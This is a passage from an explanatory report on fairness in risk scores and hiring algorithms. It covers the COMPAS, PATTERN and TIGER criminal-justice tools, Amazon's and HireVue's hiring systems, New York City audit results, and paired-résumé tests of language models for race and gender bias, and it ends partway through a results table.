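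They also object that error rates depend on who is in a group as well as on the decision rule. Suppose everyone has either a 20 percent (low-risk) or a 60 percent (high-risk) chance of a new arrest, and a county flags only the high-risk people. Group A has 500 people of each kind, and group B has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk people. The false positive rate is 33 percent in group A (200 of 600) and 11 percent in group B (80 of 720), although the county treats people with the same risk identically. If police now bring in another 1,000 low-risk people from group A, its false positive rate falls to 14 percent, even though the county treats nobody better than before. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. It is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a discriminatory rule, but the county still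 detains some people needlessly.

Calibration is also weak evidence of fairness, as defenders of a single cut-off stress. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20 percent of defendants reoffend, and the cut-off for jail is a 30 percent risk. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and rates them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. These scores would pass the test Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, that a rating means the same for both races. A single cut-off is fair only if the score also makes good use of the available information. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this can include gender, because gender-neutral scores overstate women's risk.

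### When arrests are a faulty measure of crime

All of these calculations count arrests, while the public's interest is in crimes. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, but police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps through proxies, predicts arrests perfectly well on average:

| Actual chance of offending | People in each group | Score in group A | Score in group B |
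|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 300 | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 200 | 40% | 20% |

The score is calibrated, because police arrest one in five people with a score of 20 percent in either group. But among people with that score, 40 percent in group A offend, against 80 percent in group B. If a court detains everyone with a score of 20 percent or more, it detains 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, including 35 percent of the people in group A who commit no offence and 6 percent of those in group B. An auditor with only arrest records would miss this disparity. The score would even look slightly harsh on group B, because detained people from group B have a lower predicted arrest rate than those from group A (20 percent against 28).

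For drug offences, there is strong evidence that arrests over-record Black offending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites survey-based estimates that Black people are 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences. That is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. Arrests also depend on who sells drugs and on where and how often people use them, so the ratio doesn't measure police bias alone. But differences in selling are an unlikely explanation. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs.

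Violent crime looks different. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest more often when the offender was white:

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
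| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of cases in Memphis, where 89 percent of simple-assault offenders in the data were Black, and in 54 percent of cases in Nashville, where 57 percent were Black. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data leave out unreported crimes, and some of the arrests may have been wrongful, but the data don't support the idea that arrests for violence exaggerate Black offending in the way that drug arrests do. Arrests for assault and robbery may instead understate it.

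If Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, a risk score could pass every fairness test, but an existing score might still fail them all. Fogliato and colleagues examined this case with the COMPAS data by assuming that police had missed enough white reoffenders to account for the whole difference in base rates. Under most assumptions about which white defendants these were, the disparities grew. If the missed offenders had the same mix of ratings as white defendants generally, the white false positive rate would fall from 23 to 21 percent and the false negative rate would rise from 48 to 52 percent, moving both further from the Black rates of 45 and 28 percent. PPV, the share of defendants rated medium or high risk who reoffend, would rise to 71 percent for white defendants, against 63 percent for Black defendants, so COMPAS would also fail the test that its makers preferred.

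Faulty labels also undermine the advice to use the most accurate score available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) simulated a world in which neighbourhood has little effect on crime but a large effect on the chance of arrest. Adding neighbourhood to a model that used past arrests improved its predictions of new arrests but, in some versions of the simulation, worsened its predictions of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased labels are a serious problem with no easy solution, and note that developers often respond by predicting only arrests for violent crimes.

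*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further and argues that fairness need not reduce accuracy in any way that matters. Its adjusted model gave low-risk ratings to nearly equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants. The adjustment cut the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 90 to 3, but raised the number rated low risk who were then arrested again from 231 to 421. The article argues that the second figure overstates the harm because arrests are a biased measure of offending. That is plausible for drug arrests, but showing that the harm is zero would require records of actual offending, which do not exist. The argument is also weaker against the 7 percent estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, because they counted only arrests for violent crimes.

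## Do the scores that govern release from prison treat racial groups alike?

The Broward County figures concern people awaiting trial. For release from prison, the fullest evidence comes from the US federal system, where a score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) affects how early a prisoner can leave. Unlike COMPAS, PATTERN has a public formula. The First Step Act of 2018, the law behind PATTERN, also requires the Justice Department to test it every year, including for disparities between demographic groups.

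### How PATTERN works

PATTERN is a points-based tool that uses 15 facts about a prisoner. It has separate versions for men and women, each with one score for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. General recidivism means a return to federal custody or any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, within three years of release. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a violent act in the same period.

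Age and criminal record count for far more than anything else in the men's general score. Being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal record adds 40, out of a possible 109. The current offence, past violence, escapes, misconduct in prison and refusal to pay restitution add smaller amounts. Schooling, drug treatment and completed courses take points off. The total determines whether the prisoner is rated minimum, low, medium or high risk.

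Suppose a 28-year-old man has a long record (10 to 12 points on the federal tally of criminal history), an untreated drug problem and no school diploma, but nothing else that affects his score. He gets 28 points for his age and 32 for his record, and the total of 60 makes him high risk. If he then earns a diploma, finishes residential drug treatment and completes eleven other courses and two vocational ones, he loses 20 points and drops to 40, the lowest medium-risk score. When he turns 30, he loses another 7 points and becomes low risk.

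The risk level affects a prisoner's time credits, which bring forward supervised release or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if both of their scores are minimum or low and their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over 1,080 days, or about three years, the lower rate gives 360 days of credit and the higher rate up to 540. Medium- and high-risk prisoners must also petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

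Prisoners can't always get into the programmes that would lower their scores. GAO looked at 16 prisoners' files and found that 10 prisoners had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Some of those programmes are meant for people close to release, which may explain part of the delay.

### What the federal review found

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the current version of PATTERN on 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The tool was not yet in use, so the researchers used prison records to calculate what each person would have scored. The results therefore show how the formula rates people, but not what happened once prisoners and staff began to act on the scores.

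The review measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a person who reoffended has a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At prisoners' last assessments, the four scores had AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.7 in Broward County, but for different people and over a shorter follow-up. The men's general score ranked people fairly well within every racial group, with AUCs from 0.73 for Native American men to 0.86 for Asian men.

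A good AUC within each group does not rule out racial bias. If the formula added ten undeserved points to every Black prisoner's score, the ranking among Black prisoners would stay the same, and so would the AUC. The researchers therefore also compared people of different races who had the same score. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's chance of recidivism and that of white people with the same score. A minus sign means that PATTERN over-predicted the group's risk relative to white people's.

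| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general score | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |
| Women, general score | −7.9 | −4.4 | −9.9* | +11.1 |
| Men, violence score | +4.9 | +1.3 | −2.1* | +1.4* |
| Women, violence score | +1.6 | +0.9* | −3.3* | +2.2* |

*Not statistically significant.

Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score. The National Institute of Justice calls such differences "a form of racial bias" and its leading concern about PATTERN. The over-prediction was also growing for Black prisoners. Among Black women, it rose from 6.9 points for those released a year earlier to 7.9. For Hispanic men, it shrank from about 6 points to 4.3.

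The violence score errs in the opposite direction for Black prisoners. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score, so the score understated their risk relative to that of white men. The results for women are much less certain because only 285 of the 5,157 women had a violent arrest.

The review also published counts at each risk level, which give these recidivism rates for men:

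| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score: low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| General score: medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| General score: high | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Violence score: low | 9% | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Violence score: medium | 19% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Violence score: high | 32% | 43% | 35% | 38% |

Native American men rated low risk on the general score reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk. Of these two ratings, only low risk can qualify a prisoner for the faster rate of credits.

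COMPAS passed one of the two main tests in Broward County, since Black and white defendants rated medium or high reoffended at roughly the same rate. PATTERN's general score produces worse results for Black men on both tests. Among men rated medium or high, 66 percent of Black men reoffended, compared with 72 percent of white men. Among men who did not reoffend, 41 percent of Black men had a medium or high rating, compared with 19 percent of white men.

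Different base rates explain only part of that second gap. In this sample, 50 percent of Black men and 43 percent of white men reoffended. If both groups had the positive predictive value and false negative rate of Black and white men combined, Chouldechova's formula would give false positive rates of 34.5 and 26.2 percent, a gap of about 8 points instead of 22. Over-prediction accounts for some of the rest, and so does the distribution of scores, because the average Black man scored 43, just above the cut-off of 40, while the average white man scored 30.

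Among women, base rates of reoffending can't account for any of the gap. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27 percent against 34 percent), yet the two groups' average general scores were almost identical, and slightly more Black women had a medium or high rating (21 percent against 20 percent). Among those rated medium or high, 54 percent of Black women and 63 percent of white women reoffended.

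The separate versions for men and women seem to have done most of what their designers wanted. Among people with a low general rating, 31 percent of men and 34 percent of women reoffended, and among those with a medium rating, 59 percent of men and 56 percent of women did. A high rating still overstated women's risk somewhat, since 70 percent of the women who received it reoffended, compared with 78 percent of the men. The error rates differ widely, as the earlier calculation for Broward County suggested they would. Among people who reoffended, PATTERN had given minimum or low ratings to 64 percent of the women but only 30 percent of the men. Among those who did not reoffend, it had given medium or high ratings to 11 percent of the women and 29 percent of the men.

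The review does not establish why the general score over-predicts for Black prisoners. Criminal history is a plausible cause, because it carries so many points and only 12 percent of Black men were in its lowest category, against 33 percent of white men. If police arrest Black people more often for the same drug offences, a Black prisoner's record will make his conduct look worse than it was. The same policing would also inflate his chance of a new arrest, which is the outcome the score predicts, so the true over-prediction could be larger than the 6.6 points the researchers measured. The National Institute of Justice accepts that both the criminal records and the arrest outcome may be biased. It also suggests that changes in arrest rates over time could have contributed, but that they do not fully explain the over-prediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to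 build PATTERN.

### Attempts to repair PATTERN

Before PATTERN went into use in January 2020, its developers asked for public comment and then removed two items that they believed made racial disparities worse. This did not end the over-prediction, which researchers later found to be much the same in the version without those items as in the current one. The researchers also found mistakes in how the developers had coded and scored some of the data, and the Justice Department replaced that version with the corrected 1.3 in 2022. According to the 2024 review, the corrections neither worsened nor solved the racial problem.

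In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs between risk levels on PATTERN's general scores. The National Institute of Justice says this reduced the tool's racial impact, meaning the difference in how many people from each group end up at each level. But moving the cut-offs doesn't change anyone's score, so Black and white prisoners with the same score still have different recidivism rates. Even under the new cut-offs, 59 percent of Black men in the 2019 group were rated medium or high risk on the general score, compared with 38 percent of white men.

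Moving those cut-offs would achieve little more, because a prisoner also needs a minimum or low rating on the violence score. In the 2019 group, the general score alone kept 7 percent of men out of the lower-risk group. Another 46 percent of men were rated medium or high on the violence score, so raising the general cut-off would not help them. It could help a larger share of women, because the general score alone kept out 12 percent of them.

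The federal Bureau of Prisons is also trying to have PATTERN predict new convictions instead of new arrests. In September 2023 it announced a partnership with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to gather records of reconviction. The change would help if police arrest members of some groups on weaker evidence, because arrests that did not lead to conviction would no longer count as reoffending. But it would not correct for offences that police never looked for in other neighbourhoods, or for any bias in who gets prosecuted, and past records would presumably remain among the inputs. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too early to tell whether the researchers could collect and use the data.

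A more direct fix would be to score each racial group separately, as PATTERN already does for men and women. Black men's general scores would fall, but their violence scores would rise, so some would gain credits and others might lose them. Native American prisoners' general scores would rise. Separate scoring would also treat people differently because of their race, which the law on disparate treatment is meant to prevent.

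When GAO reported, version 1.3 of PATTERN was still the latest, and the August 2024 review was the most recent. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page of official reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, listed no later one for PATTERN. The missing review matters more than most because it was to cover people released in fiscal year 2020, the first group to include prisoners who had real PATTERN scores and may have earned extra credits from them. Its results would be hard to interpret, though, because the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed both releases and arrests.

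### Louisiana's TIGER score

A poor PATTERN score slows down a federal prisoner's release. In Louisiana, a poor score stops a prisoner from asking for parole at all.

The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade ago with a federal grant of $1.75 million. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that it was meant to identify the prisoners at highest risk so that the prison could give them intensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training. According to the university, it also helped officers decide which people on parole to watch closely. Corrections officials began to use it in parole decisions in 2018, but only as one of several considerations.

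That changed in 2024, when the legislature passed laws backed by Governor Jeff Landry. One abolished parole for almost everyone whose crime took place on or after 1 August 2024. Another made a low-risk TIGER score a condition of parole for most people already in prison. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

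Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about the past: the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. Nothing a prisoner does in prison to reform affects the score. Under PATTERN, by contrast, 30 percent of men moved to a lower general risk level between their first and last assessments.

Two cases reported by ProPublica show the rule's effect. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, joined a drug treatment programme and attended anger management classes, and he had a parole hearing set for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him that his moderate score made him ineligible. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021.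 The warden praised his progress, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. Allen's success doesn't prove the score wrong, because a moderate rating describes the risk of a group. Many people in that group will not reoffend, but the board can no longer try to identify them.

About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them would have qualified for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. By January 2026, the board had released 185 people under Landry, compared with 858 in the two years before he took office, according to an analysis by ProPublica and Verite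 News.

TIGER explains only part of the fall. The Louisiana House of Representatives' *Selected Legislation from the House Committee on Administration of Criminal Justice* (2024) lists other new restrictions. Parole now requires a unanimous vote, and a prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, up from 12. Seventy cancelled hearings in four and a half months is about 16 a month, and some of those prisoners would have been denied parole, so the cancellations alone can't account for a drop of 26 a month. But this count understates the rule's effect, because it leaves out people who never got a hearing date.

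The law's author, state senator Patrick McMath, said it would clear a backlog of unrealistic applications so the board could concentrate on the most deserving prisoners. The parole board's reports give little support for this, because the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

The claim that TIGER harms Black prisoners in particular rests on the score's inputs. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that drug arrests are racially skewed. A score that counts drug convictions would carry that skew into parole. She also said that counting work history penalises people from places with few jobs. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population, so any rule that cuts parole will affect them most in absolute numbers.

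The argument is plausible, but ProPublica's reporting contains no figures on how TIGER rates Black and white prisoners, or on how often people of each race reoffend at a given rating. PATTERN shows why those figures matter. It also relies heavily on criminal history, and it over-predicts general recidivism for Black men but under-predicts violent recidivism, a pair of results nobody could have worked out from its inputs alone. The corrections department has the scores and the arrest records, so it could run the federal test on its own data. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool, and the governor's office did not respond to questions about possible racial bias.

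Scholars raised a legal objection that does not depend on race. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in April 2025 that tying parole to a score prisoners cannot improve appears to do that, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reported that the algorithm still had most of the parole board's power in May 2026.

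## What went wrong with Amazon's hiring tool and others trained on past hires?

Hiring models are often trained on an employer's own past choices, rather than on arrests as release scores are. The best-known example is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. The only public evidence about it is journalism based on unnamed sources. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people who knew the project.

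### What Amazon built

About a dozen people at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh set out to write software that would search the web for people worth recruiting. One source said they hoped for an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much like the ratings for products on Amazon. The models were trained on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

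By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its tool was not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two unnamed women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants had, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

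Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had caught, but according to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Executives lost hope and disbanded the team. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that looked almost random. The case is therefore weak evidence of what an accurate model would have done with the same résumés.

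It is also unclear how much the tool affected anyone. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had done so. In an earlier version of the story, Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool. Neither version identifies a woman who lost a job because of the tool.

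Dastin's report also doesn't say what the models were trained to predict, which makes the cause of the penalty for "women's" harder to determine. If they predicted which applicants Amazon would hire, a shortage of women in the data would not by itself produce the penalty. Amazon would also have had to hire women less often than men with otherwise similar résumés. But if the models learned to distinguish Amazon's past candidates from other people, the shortage alone could have produced the penalty.

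### How a model without a gender field learns gender

Some vendors train models on a client's current employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics, whose applicants play short computer games, trains each model to tell at least 50 of a client's current employees from random people in pymetrics' own database.

Suppose an employer does this with résumés, its workforce is 80 percent male, the comparison group is half male, and gender is unrelated to ability. The word "women's" appears on 10 percent of women's résumés and none of the men's. Three other words each appear on 30 percent of women's résumés and 10 percent of men's, independently of one another.

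| On the résumé | Share of employees | Share of comparison group | Odds of "employee" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 2% | 5% | 0.40 |
| One of the weaker words | 14% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Two particular weaker words | 2.6% | 5% | 0.52 |
| All three weaker words | 0.62% | 1.4% | 0.44 |

If the employer deletes "women's", a model can apply almost the same penalty by combining the other three words, and Amazon's models had 50,000 terms to combine. None of the three words looks gendered on its own, and some men who use them will be penalized too.

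In the classic experiment on this problem, *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies from English-language web pages, covering 28 occupations from professor to rapper. They cut the opening sentence, which gives the occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. They trained each kind once with the remaining text intact and once without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". For each occupation, they then compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier recognised correctly.

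With names and pronouns left in, the simplest classifier recognised 71 percent of male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6 percent of those the classifier found, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would have seen a smaller share of women than the data contained. Some of this gap came directly from the gendered words. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", between 5 and 12 percent of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

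Removing names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The higher the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers still recognised its women compared with its men. This correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 with names and pronouns and between 0.71 and 0.74 without them, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, classifiers trained to guess gender from the stripped text were right 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time.

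De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated what would happen if only people whose occupation a classifier identified correctly went on to the next round. The minority gender's share of the occupation shrank with each round. However, the experiment tested how well classifiers identified people's current jobs and involved no hiring decisions. Men and women in the same occupation may also have different specialties, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in the work they described.

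The classifiers of 2019 were much simpler than today's language models, but later studies of résumés, including Parasurama and Sedoc's, also found that the text still reveals gender after explicit signs of it are removed. Bommasani and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond text, since some of pymetrics' models produced racial disparities based only on how people played games.

### HireVue's video interviews

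HireVue, a Utah company, trained many of its models on interview ratings rather than an employer's past hires. Candidates answer set questions on a webcam and may also play games. For the standard interview, trained raters first score a sample of videos for qualities such as composure, and a model learns to predict their average rating. Any bias in the ratings therefore affects the model's predictions.

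HireVue's new models could also take candidates' facial movements into account until March 2020, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, by SHRM, a human-resources association. The company announced the change only in January 2021, and it removed facial analysis from older models as each came up for annual review. It said software had become so much better at analysing language that facial data added little predictive power (Zuloaga, 2021, *Industry leadership*).

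HireVue also faced outside pressure. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. According to EPIC, HireVue acknowledged the public outcry when it announced the change. But neither Zuloaga's statement nor the audit published with it includes any figure for how facial analysis affected scores by race or gender.

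ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, carried out that audit. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit examined only one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It left out HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict sales, length of service or performance reviews and so depend more directly on an employer's own records. ORCAA also accepted the company's word that it had made the promised improvements.

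In its audit, ORCAA found that HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech or sound. The rate differed across ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap between groups in how often videos went to a human reviewer. ORCAA does not report whether the candidates then got better or worse scores.

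HireVue called the audited assessment "representative", although its auditor, ORCAA, had written that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. HireVue told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), that the case overlapped substantially with what most of its candidates go through. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a firm that monitors AI for bias, replied that turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field of auditing. ORCAA described the audit's limits clearly enough, but VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see that description.

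A second audit, which HireVue (2020) commissioned from the psychologist Richard Landers, covered more of the company's methods. Landers found them generally sound but saw gaps in the evidence. Agreement between the human raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 (1 is complete agreement), somewhat lower than he thought desirable. HireVue's own tables showed no significant adverse impact by race, gender or age, but they used a cut-off at the 34th percentile, which about two-thirds of candidates would pass.

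A lenient cut-off can hide a difference between groups that matters near the top of a ranking. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. At a cut-off that 70 percent of the higher-scoring group passes, 59 percent of the other group passes, for an impact ratio of 0.84. At a cut-off that only 10 percent of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio falls to 0.57. In the use ORCAA audited, the highest-ranked candidates went straight to an in-person interview. HireVue told ORCAA that it also checks average scores and rankings, but the audit includes no results from those checks. Landers advised retesting for adverse impact with each customer's own applicants.

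### What vendors said about removing bias

HireVue disclosed more than most of its competitors. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments. Fifteen mentioned bias in some form, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products, and three named the four-fifths rule (the 0.8 threshold). Knockri, which scores videos, said its AI was unbiased because of its "full spectrum database".

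HireVue and pymetrics said they build a model and compare its selection rates across groups. If the gap is too large, they remove inputs that correlate strongly with race or gender, or give them less weight, and test again. Both said this reduced accuracy only slightly. They use the protected trait when adjusting the model but not when scoring applicants, which is meant to avoid disparate treatment.

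Raghavan and colleagues accepted that this can reduce disparities, but they noted that removing an input can discard useful information about ability along with information about race. Ranking people only against others of their own group would preserve more of the information about ability, but Congress banned that practice in employment testing in 1991. They also noted that equal selection rates don't show that a test works equally well for everyone. For example, a model that picked good male candidates accurately and chose women at random could pass the four-fifths rule.

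A vendor that removes disparities to meet that rule also removes the legal pressure to prove that its test predicts anything, because the 1978 guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact. Most vendors did not make clear on their websites whether or how they had validated their models. Good&Co, a maker of personality questionnaires, published fairly rigorous studies of its questionnaire, but not of the algorithm that used the answers to judge "culture fit". Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public claims, so the vendors may have done more validation in private.

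### What is known about the tools in use now

New York City's audit law has since made some results public. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 bias audits of hiring tools published between July 2023 and November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

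The 53 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because each audit makes many comparisons and some involve very few people. In 41 percent of the comparisons with a low ratio, a non-white group did worse than a white one, and the rest had no clear pattern. But a clean audit is not very reassuring either, because 83 percent of the audits were missing race or sex for some applicants. If those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28 percent of the reported ratios could still be below 0.8, depending on how many of the applicants with missing data the tool had selected. Some audits did not use real applicants, and a few auditors scored invented ones with a random-number function.

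The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same HireVue results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Pooling can hide a great deal, as Bommasani and colleagues showed. They studied nearly 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

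Looking at each position separately gave a different picture:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 0.5% |

These figures account for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Black applicants sent 26 percent of their applications to the affected positions. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as applicants from the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. These disparities arose even though the games contain no overt information about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. One possible reason is that pymetrics tested its models on people who differed from those who later applied, a risk that Raghavan and colleagues had warned about.

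When employers share a vendor, the same person can also be rejected repeatedly. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than would be expected by chance. Applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, so new applications within that time are usually judged on the same results.

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the applicants the models passed over would have done the jobs well, or how often employers overruled the models. About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think this makes their count of affected positions too low, but that assumes these applicants fared much like those who did state it. The results do not necessarily apply to software that ranks résumés, let alone to the language models some employers now use for the task. The researchers had no data from any other vendor and knew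 of no workable way to get it.

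## Do language models favour some applicants by race or gender?

Vendors such as pymetrics keep their models private, but anyone can pay to use a general-purpose language model, so outsiders can test one without its maker's help. Most outside testers use the paired-résumé audit, a method from field experiments on human employers. A researcher makes two copies of a résumé, puts a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively white name on the other, and submits both. Only the names differ, so if one kind of name gets better answers over many pairs, the name is the reason. Researchers test for gender bias in the same way, using men's and women's names.

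### A worked example

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models this way. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The model saw one application at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

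The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. Its answers were these:

| Answers to the two applications | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the white-coded name | 953 |
| Yes only to the Black-coded name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

Only the 1,396 pairs with different answers affect the gap in callback rates, because pairs with the same answer add equally to both groups' rates. The white-coded name got the callback in 953 of those 1,396 pairs and the other name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-coded names.

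McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 pairs would go each way. The test takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1 as a small correction, squares the result and divides it by the sum of the counts:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

By chance alone, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20, and 10.83 only one time in 1,000. The test treats all pairs as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. Allowing for that, Gao and colleagues estimate that the gap is between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

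This gap is small by the usual American measure. GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of applications, with callback rates of about 92 percent for white-coded names and 90 percent for Black-coded names, an impact ratio of 0.98. But the ratio is high largely because the model accepted most applications, as with HireVue's low cut-off. It rejected about 10 percent of applications with Black-coded names and 8 percent of those with white-coded names, so the risk of rejection was about a quarter higher for applicants with Black-coded names.

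### The gap in later models

None of the newer models reproduced GPT-3.5's preference. The gaps in this table are in percentage points, and are positive when they favour white-coded or male names and negative when they favour Black-coded or female names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16* | −0.53 |
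| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
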